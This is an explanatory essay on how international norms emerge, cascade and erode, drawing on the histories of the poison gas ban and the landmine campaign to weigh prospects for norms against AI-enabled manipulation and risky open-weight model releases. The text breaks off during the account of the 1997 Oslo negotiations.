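# How international norms against harmful AI uses could emerge, spread or erode

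## What an international norm is and how it spreads

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states, or other actors in international affairs, ought to behave. Treaties contain some norms, and others exist only in what governments say to one another and what they object to. For instance, governments expect each other not to use poison gas or jail foreign ambassadors, and they usually protest when one does. No police force has authority over states, so norms do much of the restraining that courts and prisons do within a country.

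Governments and companies might come to share an expectation that nobody uses artificial intelligence (AI) to manipulate people by deception, or that nobody irreversibly releases a dangerous AI model. They might also announce such an expectation and then ignore it. Most of the evidence on which outcome is more likely comes from older norms. Political scientists have studied for some thirty years how those norms began and why some spread across the world while others stalled.

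### Norms, laws, habits and pledges

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", such as doctors, soldiers or states. Most scholars agree on this definition. What counts as appropriate depends on the judgement of a community. Finnemore and Sikkink call this prescriptive quality "oughtness" and hold that it sets norms apart from other kinds of rule. People recognise a breach by the disapproval it draws, and compliance by praise or, where the norm is so settled that nobody thinks about it, by the lack of any reaction.

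Queuing at a bakery is a norm. Someone who walks straight to the counter breaks no law, but the people waiting will object, and most onlookers will think them right to. Buying rye bread there every morning for ten years is a habit, because nobody will mind if the customer asks for white bread tomorrow. Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, a short encyclopedia entry, add that a norm rests on two beliefs, one about what other people do and another about what other people think one ought to do. Compliance is conditional on both. A customer who sees everybody pushing in will soon push in too, and so may one who wrongly believes that everybody does.

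The treatment of medics in war is a diplomatic example. Commanders in the mid-nineteenth century regarded captured medical staff as spoils. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker shaken by the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted a treaty, the first Geneva Convention, under which medics and the wounded count as neutrals. Today a government whose troops hit a field hospital will typically deny it, call it a mistake or allege that fighters were hiding inside, but will hardly ever say that field hospitals are fair targets.

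A norm can be written into a treaty or other law, meaning a text that some recognised procedure has made binding. This is useful because the text settles what counts as a violation and can set out how states coordinate their response. Norms can also exist without law. Women's suffrage had begun to spread rapidly from country to country before any international rule required it. And if nobody cares when a treaty is breached, there is very little norm behind it.

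A voluntary pledge, unlike a norm, is a statement by one actor about its own future conduct. A company that promises to test its AI models before release can withdraw the promise as easily as it made it. A norm exists once others hold both the company and its competitors to that standard, including competitors that promised nothing.

Calling something a norm does not mean it is good. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery rested on norms, because slaveholders and many others thought it proper. An expectation that developers should publish their models for anyone to download would be a norm, and so would an expectation that they should not.

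### The life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's development into emergence, cascade and internalisation. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons.

New norms depend on norm entrepreneurs, which are people, organisations or states that work to persuade others to adopt a norm. Dunant was one, as were Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Emmeline Pankhurst in the campaign for women's votes. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very hard to explain such people's motives without empathy, altruism or belief in an idea. Self-interest also plays a part, but people may have to be persuaded to see their interests differently. Dunant's colleagues had to convince generals that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims, and suffragists had to convince most women that the vote was in their interest.

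Norm entrepreneurs work by persuasion, and much of that involves choosing the right name for a practice. Campaigners against the cutting of girls' genitals had little success while they called it "female circumcision", because many people value male circumcision. They did better once they called it mutilation and classed it as violence against women, which established human rights norms covered. Scholars call this grafting, which means presenting a new norm as an extension of one that people already accept. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work through, and its staff influence which norms it promotes. Economists at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

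A cascade is the rapid spread of a norm after a critical mass of states has adopted it. Early adopters, international organisations and campaign networks press the remaining governments with diplomatic praise and censure, backed by material rewards or sanctions. Finnemore and Sikkink call this mechanism socialisation. After the first Geneva Convention, for example, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers and publicised violations. Governments give in out of a desire for legitimacy, conformity or esteem, so their leaders need not find the original argument convincing. Approval abroad strengthens leaders whose citizens compare them with foreign governments, adopting what others have adopted shows that a state belongs, and leaders like to think well of themselves.

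Women's suffrage, for example, spread slowly at first and then much faster. Between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, twenty countries granted women the vote, all under strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, several of them without any domestic pressure. The rate rose from about one country every four years to more than two a year.

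In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and conform almost automatically, largely out of habit. The actors at this stage are professions and bureaucracies, which train their members to value certain things. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. Internalised norms are powerful and hard to notice because people rarely argue about them.

Many norms never get that far, and Finnemore and Sikkink collect several hypotheses about which ones do. Norms may be more likely to succeed if they are clear and specific, if admired states already hold them, or if they appear after a war or economic collapse has discredited older ideas. The most concrete hypothesis, from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, is that norms spread easily across cultures when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short, or when they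 concern legal equality of opportunity. This would explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's votes succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, with many of the same organisers, failed. If this hypothesis is right, a norm against AI-enabled manipulation is less likely to spread, because the harm is seldom bodily and the causal chain is long. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, does not accept the hypothesis. He denies that chemical weapons are more terrible than others that no comparable taboo covers, so in his view their nature alone cannot explain the ban.

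### When a norm tips

A norm moves from emergence to cascade at the tipping point, after which other states adopt it mainly because so many already have. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively propose two conditions for reaching that point. The first is that enough states adopt the norm, since tipping "rarely occurs before one-third of the total states in the system adopt". In 1930, twenty states had women's suffrage, roughly a third of all states at the time. The campaign against landmines had the support of about the same share, sixty governments, shortly before its cascade in 1997. Where there is a treaty, the number of ratifications needed to bring it into force may be a rough proxy for critical mass.

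The other condition concerns which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if, without it, "achievement of the substantive norm goal is compromised". France and Britain were critical to banning landmines because they made them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state may also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. In Finnemore and Sikkink's view, not every critical state has to adopt the norm, and the landmine norm cascaded without the United States. They do not say how many can stay out before the goal suffers. For AI, this condition may be the harder of the two to meet. A norm on how developers release their models could gain the support of two-thirds of the world's governments and still change little if the few countries that host the leading developers did not adopt it.

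Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or can predict when one will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had already shown why such predictions are so difficult. His model covers any yes-or-no choice whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have chosen the same way, and his running example is a crowd that might riot. Each actor has a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks and that actor joins too.

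A norm's spread can depend on how many others each actor needs to see adopt it first. If 100 actors have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the actor with threshold 0 adopts first, followed by the actor with threshold 1, then the actor with threshold 2, until all 100 have adopted. If the actor with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, everyone after the first actor would need at least two adopters, so adoption would stop at one, even though the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51.

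In symbols, let r(t) be the share of actors that have adopted by step t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone whose threshold the current level satisfies will have joined by the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and adoption comes to rest at the first level where F(r) = r. For the original group that level is 100 per cent. For the altered group it is 1 per cent. An entrepreneur who talked just one of the two actors with threshold 2 into adopting early would set the altered group moving again, and the other 98 would follow.

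This makes norm cascades hard to predict. Knowing how many governments support a norm, or how favourable they are on average, is not enough, because a gap at one point in the distribution of thresholds can determine whether the norm spreads. Governments do not publish their thresholds and may not know them. Granovetter also warns against inferring individual dispositions from a collective outcome. A norm that stalled may have had nearly as much goodwill behind it as one that spread worldwide, and the one that spread may have few sincere believers. The one-third figure is best read as a description of some past cases.

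The model is also simpler than world politics. In its basic form every actor counts equally, whereas critical states are thought to count for far more than others. Actors who have joined cannot leave, so the model cannot represent states that abandon a norm. Granovetter also takes preferences as given, while norm entrepreneurs work to change them, which in his terms means lowering thresholds.

### Objections to the life cycle

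One weakness of Finnemore and Sikkink's account is that its examples come mainly from women's rights and the laws of war, and mostly from campaigns that succeeded. They acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point, and they discuss temperance, but nearly all their evidence about tipping comes from norms that did. This evidence can show that successful norms had the backing of entrepreneurs, organisations and a third of all states, but not how many failed norms had the same backing.

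Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, object to the limited role of people in the model. In the model, norm entrepreneurs put pressure on states from outside at the start and then disappear, although states and US presidents can also be entrepreneurs. Domestic politics also matters less in the model as a norm spreads, although legislatures and courts continue to decide what the norm means in practice. The model also leaves out opponents. Later scholars added the norm antipreneur, an actor that works to block a new norm and defend the status quo. Alan Bloomfield's example is Russia's resistance to the doctrine that states have a responsibility to protect populations from atrocities.

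Norms may also arise without an entrepreneur. Dal Mastio and Panizza cite work by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Militaries that develop, test and deploy such weapons can establish what counts as appropriate through practice alone, before any public debate. Norms for releasing AI models could form the same way, with people coming to expect developers to do whatever the leading ones do.

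Companies fit the model less easily than states do. Finnemore and Sikkink briefly mention that environmental activists sometimes go directly to firms, as they did over McDonald's sandwich containers. Dal Mastio and Panizza give a fuller example from Peter Dauvergne's study of plastic microbeads, which companies phased out quickly, though unevenly, in response to scientific agreement and activist pressure. It helped that this change was inexpensive, whereas holding back a valuable AI model is expensive.

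Scholars disagree most deeply about the end of the cycle. Orchard and Wiener describe a "stability assumption" in the model, that a norm's meaning becomes fixed once international institutions have adopted it. In *Norm internalisation revisited*, García Iommi (2019) keeps the life cycle as a powerful aid to thinking but revises its last part, using the prohibition of torture as a test case. She considers a norm internalised when it has formal validity, social recognition and cultural validation at once. Roughly, this means that official texts contain it, the relevant groups treat it as binding, and individuals accept it in the light of their own background. Internalisation does not guarantee compliance, and people still argue over how the norm applies. She also adds a fourth stage, regression, which norms enter when they become obsolete, change or are replaced.

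With that amendment, the model is still useful, mainly as a guide to what to look for. Moral argument by a few campaigners matters a lot before the tipping point and much less afterwards, when governments watch each other. Anyone judging the prospects of a proposed AI norm should therefore find out how far it has spread before asking whether its advocates are persuasive.

### Four signs of strength

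If a norm can weaken even after nearly everyone has accepted it, observers need a way to judge its strength at a given time. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann proposed four indicators in 2019, which Dal Mastio and Panizza summarise. The indicators cover both what actors say about a norm and how far it guides what they do.

| Sign of strength | Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's term | Where an observer looks |
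|---|---|---|
| Stated acceptance | Concordance | Treaty membership, votes, official statements |
| Compliance | Compliance | The conduct of those whom the norm addresses, and how many of them conform |
| Implementation in law and practice | Implementation | National statutes, military manuals, agencies and budgets, company procedures |
| Reaction of others to violations | Third-party reactions | Protests, sanctions and prosecutions, or silence |

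A norm can look strong on one of these four measures and weak on another. A government may sign a treaty, for example, and pass no law to carry it out. Compliance can make a norm look stronger than it is, because a state that has no use for a weapon gives up nothing by complying with a ban on it, and because some violations stay secret. Reactions are informative because a government that imposes sanctions over another's breach usually gives something up to do so, but they can be observed only after a breach. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, propose looking at the beliefs, statements and actions of non-state actors as well as states, which matters wherever private companies control the technology. There is no generally accepted method. According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a survey of the field, scholars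 who start from different concepts have often reached competing conclusions about how robust norms are.

Violating a norm is evidence against compliance, but it may also be evidence that the norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which explained at length why it had to keep landmines in South Korea. Without a norm against the mines, it would have had nothing to explain. A government that denies an act concedes that the act would be wrong, and one that pleads special circumstances concedes that the rule normally applies. *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, extends the point to governments that reject a norm outright. They too almost always give reasons, which confirms that the norm exists.

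An excuse for breaking a norm shows that the norm exists, but not that it is strong, and the kind of excuse matters. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) separates disputes about application, where a government argues that the rule does not cover this situation, from disputes about validity, where it argues that the rule should not exist. Across six cases, from privateering to the ban on torture, *International Norm Disputes* (2023) links decline to attacks on a norm's validity, while norms tend to survive disputes over their application. But Lesch and colleagues warn that a government can present a fundamental challenge as a dispute about application, and that repeated narrow readings can leave a norm with little substance.

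## The ban on poison gas, 1899–1997

Governments have tried to outlaw poison gas for longer than almost any other modern weapon. They agreed on a first ban in 1899, broke it in 1915 and replaced it in 1925, but had no inspectors to check compliance until 1997.

### A promise about a weapon nobody had

Delegates from twenty-six governments met at The Hague in 1899 to set limits on warfare. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, whose text the International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces, barred its signatories from using projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. This narrow wording did not cover shells that also scattered shrapnel, which had a second object, or gas released from cylinders, which involved no projectile. The declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying once a country outside it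 joined the fighting.

No army had a gas shell in 1899. *Norms and Deterrence*, a 1996 essay by Price and Tannenwald on why states so rarely use chemical and nuclear weapons, argues that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered much. The United States did not join the ban. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody had shown such shells to be crueller than other weapons.

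The move to lethal gas began with tear gas. *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history of chemical and biological warfare by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes French troops using irritant cartridges early in the First World War. British chemists also offered their army an irritant. The army thought it was not poisonous enough to break the Hague rules, but rejected it for fear that the Germans would copy it. German gunners fired 3,000 irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914 and 18,000 at Bolimow, on the eastern front, three months later. SIPRI concludes that once the German command was used to irritants on that scale, it was probably going to move to deadlier chemicals sooner or later. Trench deadlock and a shortage of explosives hastened the move.

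On 22 April 1915 German troops opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along about six kilometres of front at Ypres, in Belgium, and let the wind carry the gas into the opposing trenches. The declaration covered only projectiles, so releasing gas from cylinders arguably complied with its wording. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than shattering soldiers with artillery, which challenged the validity of the ban itself. The Allies decided within weeks to retaliate with gas. By July 1918 gas made up half the munitions in a typical German divisional dump.

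Common estimates for the whole of the First World War are about 1.3 million gas casualties and 90,000 deaths. *Poison Gas*, on the campaign website Arming All Sides, gives half a million casualties and 25,000 deaths on the western front and treats Russia's losses as unknown. Historians still dispute the Russian figures. On any of these counts, gas killed only a small share of the people it injured. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013) puts the share below 5 per cent. British clearing stations admitted 160,970 gas casualties from July 1917 onwards, of whom 1,859 died, just over 1 per cent. Guns killed far more people, and masks gave good protection against most gases. The death toll alone therefore does not explain why people found gas especially horrifying.

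### How the Geneva Protocol became a promise not to go first

Part of the explanation is that supporters of gas oversold it. After the war, chemical firms in Britain and the United States wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive. Both described future gas attacks in lurid terms, and opponents of gas repeated their descriptions. Price and Tannenwald argue that this campaign backfired by putting a new ban on the agenda.

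The first attempt came at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. A subcommittee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. The treaty never took effect, because France objected to its rules on submarines.

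The gas clause survived in the Geneva Protocol, which came out of a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade. The United States proposed to stop exports of poison gas. France suggested a separate agreement on use, and Poland asked for it to cover bacteriological weapons as well, according to *Primary Documents*. The protocol opens by stating that world opinion had already "justly condemned" gas. The same paragraph defines the weapon, as The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) points out. It covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and all similar liquids, materials and devices, so the ban no longer depended on how the gas was delivered.

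The drafters grafted the new rule onto the Hague declaration, which had lost nearly all its force. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) calls the declaration defunct by then and finds that no worldwide agreement had replaced it. British forces had used a new gas device in Russia in 1919. Delegates could still sign believing that they were only repeating an old rule. Price and Tannenwald think it unlikely that they would have agreed without the Hague declaration. Nobody can test that, but the Hague ban did serve as a precedent, even though it had failed completely in its first war. Drafters borrowed from one text to the next, from The Hague through Versailles and Washington to Geneva.

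The Protocol forbade only the use of gas, so states could still make it, store it and train troops to use it. It provided for no inspectors or penalties, and it bound each party only towards other parties. Many governments added reservations, which limit what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. Britain, for instance, reserved the right to disregard the Protocol towards any enemy that broke it or whose allies did. BnB Legal's *Geneva Protocol 1925* concludes that these reservations, together with the Protocol's contractual character, turned it into an agreement not to use gas first.

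The United States and Japan signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it before the Second World War. US Senator David Reed argued that the ban would force soldiers to bayonet or blow up enemies whom gas would have blinded for only an hour.

### Why armies held back gas in the Second World War

Many people expected armies to use gas in the next war. The main belligerents of the Second World War began with modest stocks and ended with more gas than all armies had used in the First, yet apart from a few incidents they did not use it on the battlefields of Europe. Germany did, however, murder people with poison gas in its camps on an enormous scale. Historians and political scientists have offered three main explanations for the restraint on the battlefield: fear of retaliation, unprepared armies and a taboo on the weapon.

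Fear of retaliation has the most direct support. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, reports that the Allies were always going to treat enemy use of gas as the trigger for their own, and that the Axis governments knew their enemies had gas. Fear of retaliation also fits the two large cases of use in the period. Italian aircraft sprayed mustard gas over Ethiopia in 1935–36 to guard the flanks of advancing columns, disrupt communications and turn retreats into routs. The Ethiopians had no gas of their own and nothing to protect their skin. In China, Japanese units lit thousands of irritant candles to cover assaults. At Ichang in October 1941 they bombed and shelled Chinese troops, who had no masks and were barefoot or in straw sandals, with a mixture of mustard gas and lewisite, another blistering agent. Reports counted 1,600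 gas casualties, 600 of them fatal.

But fear of retaliation does not explain why governments feared gas in particular. They bombed cities and sank merchant ships, although the enemy could and did reply in kind. Price and Tannenwald also list wars in which nobody used gas even though the opponent could not have replied, including Spain, Korea, Algeria and Vietnam. Vietnam belongs on the list only if tear gas is left out, since American forces used large amounts of it there. They rely most on the Pacific war, where gas might have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. They write that there was no threat of retaliation in that war, but this is too strong, because Japan had stocks of gas and had been using them against China, an American ally.

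The political scientist Jeffrey Legro is known for the second explanation, that armies whose habits and doctrine had no place for gas were not ready to use it. Legro's short chapter *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000) covers the German case. When war began, many of the newest agents were not available in a form that troops could deliver. Early victories with conventional weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials then made gas a low priority, independently of the fear of Allied retaliation.

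Japan, whose army had prepared for gas warfare and did use gas, supports this explanation. The army began gas training in 1933 and production in 1934, and its own general staff decided whether to use gas in China. It issued pamphlets on how well gas had worked in each battle. Still, poor preparation explains the lack of gas use in 1940 better than in 1944, when stocks were much larger, and it does not explain why most armies had prepared so little. Price and Tannenwald attribute this to legal and moral opposition, and armies also disliked gas for practical reasons. At Loos in 1915, British officers had watched their own gas blow back over their men and injure some 2,500 of them.

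Price argues that a taboo had set gas apart as a category. In his view, politicians had spent twenty years describing gas as something civilised nations did not use, which made using it a major political step. Otherwise, armies might have come to treat gas as ordinary ammunition. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China seem to contradict this explanation, but Price and Tannenwald argue that the taboo had always been weaker in wars against peoples whom Europeans called uncivilised. Italian officials described the Ethiopians this way. But the victims in both wars were also unable to retaliate, so these cases cannot show whether the attackers' contempt or their safety from retaliation mattered more.

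Better evidence comes from a 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* reports that 24 per cent favoured using gas against Japan first, and another 67 per cent favoured using it only in retaliation. Few rejected gas altogether, and Japan had already used it against others. The majority view closely matched the Protocol with its reservations, as well as President Roosevelt's public pledge in 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did so first. The survey cannot explain the decision not to use gas, because soldiers did not make it, but it suggests that the norm in force was a rule against first use, with no general revulsion behind it.

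The taboo and the fear of retaliation mostly reinforced each other. The rule set a limit that both sides could easily recognise, and their stockpiles gave them a reason to respect it. In Ethiopia and China, the victims had no stockpiles with which to retaliate, and the rule alone did not prevent gas attacks.

### Iraq and the silence of others

Iraq used mustard gas and later nerve agents in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and also gassed its own Kurdish citizens. The casualty figures are unreliable. *Chemical weapons table*, by Scientists for Global Responsibility, lists 100,000 Iranian casualties and 20,000 deaths, both with question marks, and roughly 5,000 deaths from the 1988 attacks on the Kurds.

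In March 1984, United Nations experts confirmed that mustard gas and a nerve agent had been used in Iran. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons that month but did not name Iraq until 1986, and it never imposed sanctions for the attacks. The United States restored full diplomatic relations with Iraq in November 1984. In 1988 the US Senate voted to punish Iraq for gassing the Kurds, but the administration opposed the bill and it did not become law.

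War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, attributes weak reactions of this kind to a hierarchy of victims, in which governments care more about attacks on Westerners. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, drew a similar distinction in 1988 when he told Europeans that they lived "on a civilized continent". A simpler reason is that Washington, Moscow and most Arab governments did not want Iran to win. In Syria, according to Price's *The World's Red Line* (2013), a gas attack in 2013 moved governments that more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. That response is hard to explain by the victims' nationality alone.

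Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, when it declared support for the general rule and pleaded self-defence. It did not argue, as Senator Reed had, that gas was humane. Price and Tannenwald see this as a sign that the norm had grown stronger since the 1920s. Almost every state now said it accepted the norm, but Iraq had still broken it, the Protocol required almost nothing to implement it, and other governments barely reacted. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the Protocol, again without naming Iraq. They also called for the long-running negotiations on a treaty banning the weapons themselves to conclude quickly.

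### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

Negotiators in Geneva finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, states began to sign it in January 1993, and it came into force on 29 April 1997. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stockpiles, had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and in 1991 the American government said that it would give up its claim to retaliate in kind. The Convention allows no reservations to its articles, so no member could keep a right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

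The Convention bans developing, making, storing, transferring and using chemical weapons, and helping anyone else to do so. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally hold chlorine that would be banned in a bomb. This definition also covers newly invented nerve agents without any amendment.

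A state that joins has thirty days to declare its stockpiles and factories. It must then destroy them at its own expense. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction. The original deadline was ten years after the treaty came into force, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both were late, but inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents.

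Civilian industry can make the same chemicals again, so the Convention lists the most relevant ones in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may keep at most one tonne of these in total, for research, medical and protective purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, including several ingredients of nerve agents. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that firms make in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Firms report production above set thresholds, and inspectors visit some of the plants.

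These routine checks cover only what a state declares. To investigate anything else, any member may request a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the request only if three-quarters of its members vote within twelve hours that it is frivolous, abusive or beyond the treaty's scope. The accused state has no right to refuse the inspection. It gets at least twelve hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and it must let the team into the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival. Under the treaty's managed access rules, the state may cover sensitive equipment or close off some rooms, but it must then try to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

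No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. A state that requests one risks finding nothing, revealing its intelligence sources and prompting a request against itself. If the treaty's strongest tool has deterred cheating, it has done so only through the possibility that a state might use it.

Each member must also make the banned acts a crime under its own law, which provides the implementation that the Geneva Protocol lacked. Members can refer grave cases to the United Nations. They may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. The main American industry association, whose predecessors had lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, campaigned for this treaty.

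The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, roughly a third of the world's states. Hungary supplied the last in October 1996, before either the United States or Russia had ratified. The US Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect, when American companies were about to face its limits on trade with non-members. This fits the idea that early adopters put pressure on the rest, although here the pressure was commercial as well as moral. Some Arab governments held out because of Israel's nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald observe that these governments disputed who might possess weapons of mass destruction and seldom defended the use of gas.

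### The disputed line around tear gas

The Convention lets police use riot-control agents such as tear gas but forbids them "as a method of warfare", a phrase it does not define. The United States reads it narrowly and reserves the option of using tear gas in war to save lives, for instance to control rioting prisoners or to rescue a downed pilot. Most other members favour a broader ban.

The case for banning irritants along with deadlier gases rests partly on what happened in 1914 and 1915, when irritants accustomed commanders to chemical warfare and gave them the shells and tactics for it. Soldiers under a gas attack also cannot immediately tell whether the gas is tear gas, so they may retaliate with something worse. Irritants can also cause serious harm themselves. The Japanese army in China regarded them as lawful because they caused neither death nor permanent injury, yet one of its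 own pamphlets describes Chinese soldiers who bled from the nose and mouth and suffocated after inhaling one.

Defenders of the law enforcement exception also have a serious argument, because police without tear gas may use guns instead. But the exception can be stretched to cover more than tear gas. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than a hundred hostages died. The use of tear gas on the battlefield in Ukraine has since tested the ban on using it in war.

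### What helped the ban

Gas was a simple category that soldiers and journalists could recognise without measuring anything. A rule of "no gas" also left less to argue about than "no gas against cities", which the experts in Washington had preferred. Tear gas shows how much trouble even one unclear case can cause. The simplicity was partly a political achievement, since chemistry did not require statesmen to put chlorine and mustard gas in one class and high explosives in another.

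The harm from gas was also visible. It burned and blinded soldiers, and doctors and laboratories could often confirm the cause. Proof did not guarantee a response, as Iran found when Iraq attacked it with gas in the 1980s.

Scholars disagree about how much the limited military value of gas helped the ban. Price and Tannenwald deny that states banned gas because it was useless, and point out that armies often assessed it favourably. The cases suggest that its value depended on the target. Gas was of modest value against troops with masks and training, so strong armies could give it up without losing much, but it was of considerable value against people without them. Nearly all the serious violations after 1918 were against such unprotected people.

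Inspection was the last part added to the ban, and it gave members a new way to check on one another. It worked because chemical weapons are physical objects that need factories and depots, so inspectors can count them and watch workers destroy them.

AI-enabled manipulation has little in common with poison gas. It is hard to separate from ordinary advertising and campaigning, its victims may never know they were manipulated, it is useful to strong and weak actors alike, and it leaves no stockpile to count. The release of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, is somewhat more similar to gas use, because it is a clear, public act and a breach would be easy to see. But experts may disagree about which models are dangerous, giving up release can be expensive for a developer, and nobody can destroy every copy afterwards. The Convention's rules also depend on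 a chemical's purpose, which is why chlorine stays legal in a waterworks. This approach suits open-weight models poorly, because a developer cannot control what people use a model for once they download it.

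## The campaign against landmines, 1991–1999

Campaigners against anti-personnel mines, small explosives that go off when a person steps on them or trips a wire, won a treaty about five years after forming a coalition. Governments had taken nearly a century to build a working ban on poison gas. Charities and medium-sized states secured the mine treaty, which opened for signature in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

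### From surgeons' records to a coalition

Mines stay in the ground when armies leave, and farmers and children set them off years later. Much of the early evidence of this harm came from surgeons. In 1991 Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver described 754 mine victims whom the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had treated at two of its hospitals. *Pattern of blast injuries*, a later review of the medical literature, sets out the three patterns of injury they found. People who step on a buried mine lose a leg and often injure the other. A tripwire mine scatters fragments across the victim's body, sometimes into the chest and abdomen. People who pick up a mine often die, or lose an arm and suffer severe injuries to the face. *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices* calls Coupland and Korver's work an important basis of the campaign that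 followed. Their evidence suited a campaign because the harm was physical and its cause was hard to dispute.

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. The Nobel Prize website's history, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, lists them as Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it, recalls in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that development, refugee and medical charities all had to rearrange their programmes around mined land. The coalition had no central office, and each member chose how to campaign at home. Frequent faxes kept members so well informed that they often heard of developments before governments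 did. By 1999 the campaign had more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries.

The campaign's founders demanded a total ban from the start. ICBL-CMC's *Why the ban on landmines*, on the campaign's website, gives the reason: a mine explodes whether a soldier or a civilian steps on it, so no rule about careful use would solve the problem. Like "no gas", "no mines" also left less to argue about than a rule about careful use would have.

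### Stalemate under the consensus rule

Protocol II of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already regulated how armies could use mines, and its members met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen it. They decided by consensus, so any participating state could block a decision. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe widespread dismay when the talks closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996. More than forty governments wanted a total ban by then, but the amended protocol only restricted mines. It also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. The ICRC, for which both Maslen and Herby worked, feared that governments would claim some other primary purpose for mines that were obviously meant for people.

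Campaigners had meanwhile asked sympathetic governments to identify themselves and meet as a group. At the group's third meeting, as the Geneva talks ended, Canada offered to host a conference for states that wanted a ban.

### From Ottawa to Oslo

Fifty governments took part in that conference, in Ottawa in October 1996. They adopted a declaration that committed them to work for a treaty at the earliest possible date but set no deadline (Maresca 2009). Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then closed the meeting by inviting every government to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. The campaigners cheered. In RFK Human Rights' *Protection from landmines and non-violence*, Williams remembers the governments' silence as "deafening" and says that even the keenest of them were horrified. But the governments could hardly refuse to negotiate a ban they had just declared themselves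 in favour of.

Austria circulated a draft within weeks. In December the United Nations General Assembly voted by 157 to none, with ten abstentions, for a binding agreement as soon as possible. Delegates from 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, and 121 countries sent experts to Bonn in April to discuss how to verify a ban. In Brussels in June, 97 of the 156 governments present signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban and sent the Austrian text on to a final conference in Oslo.

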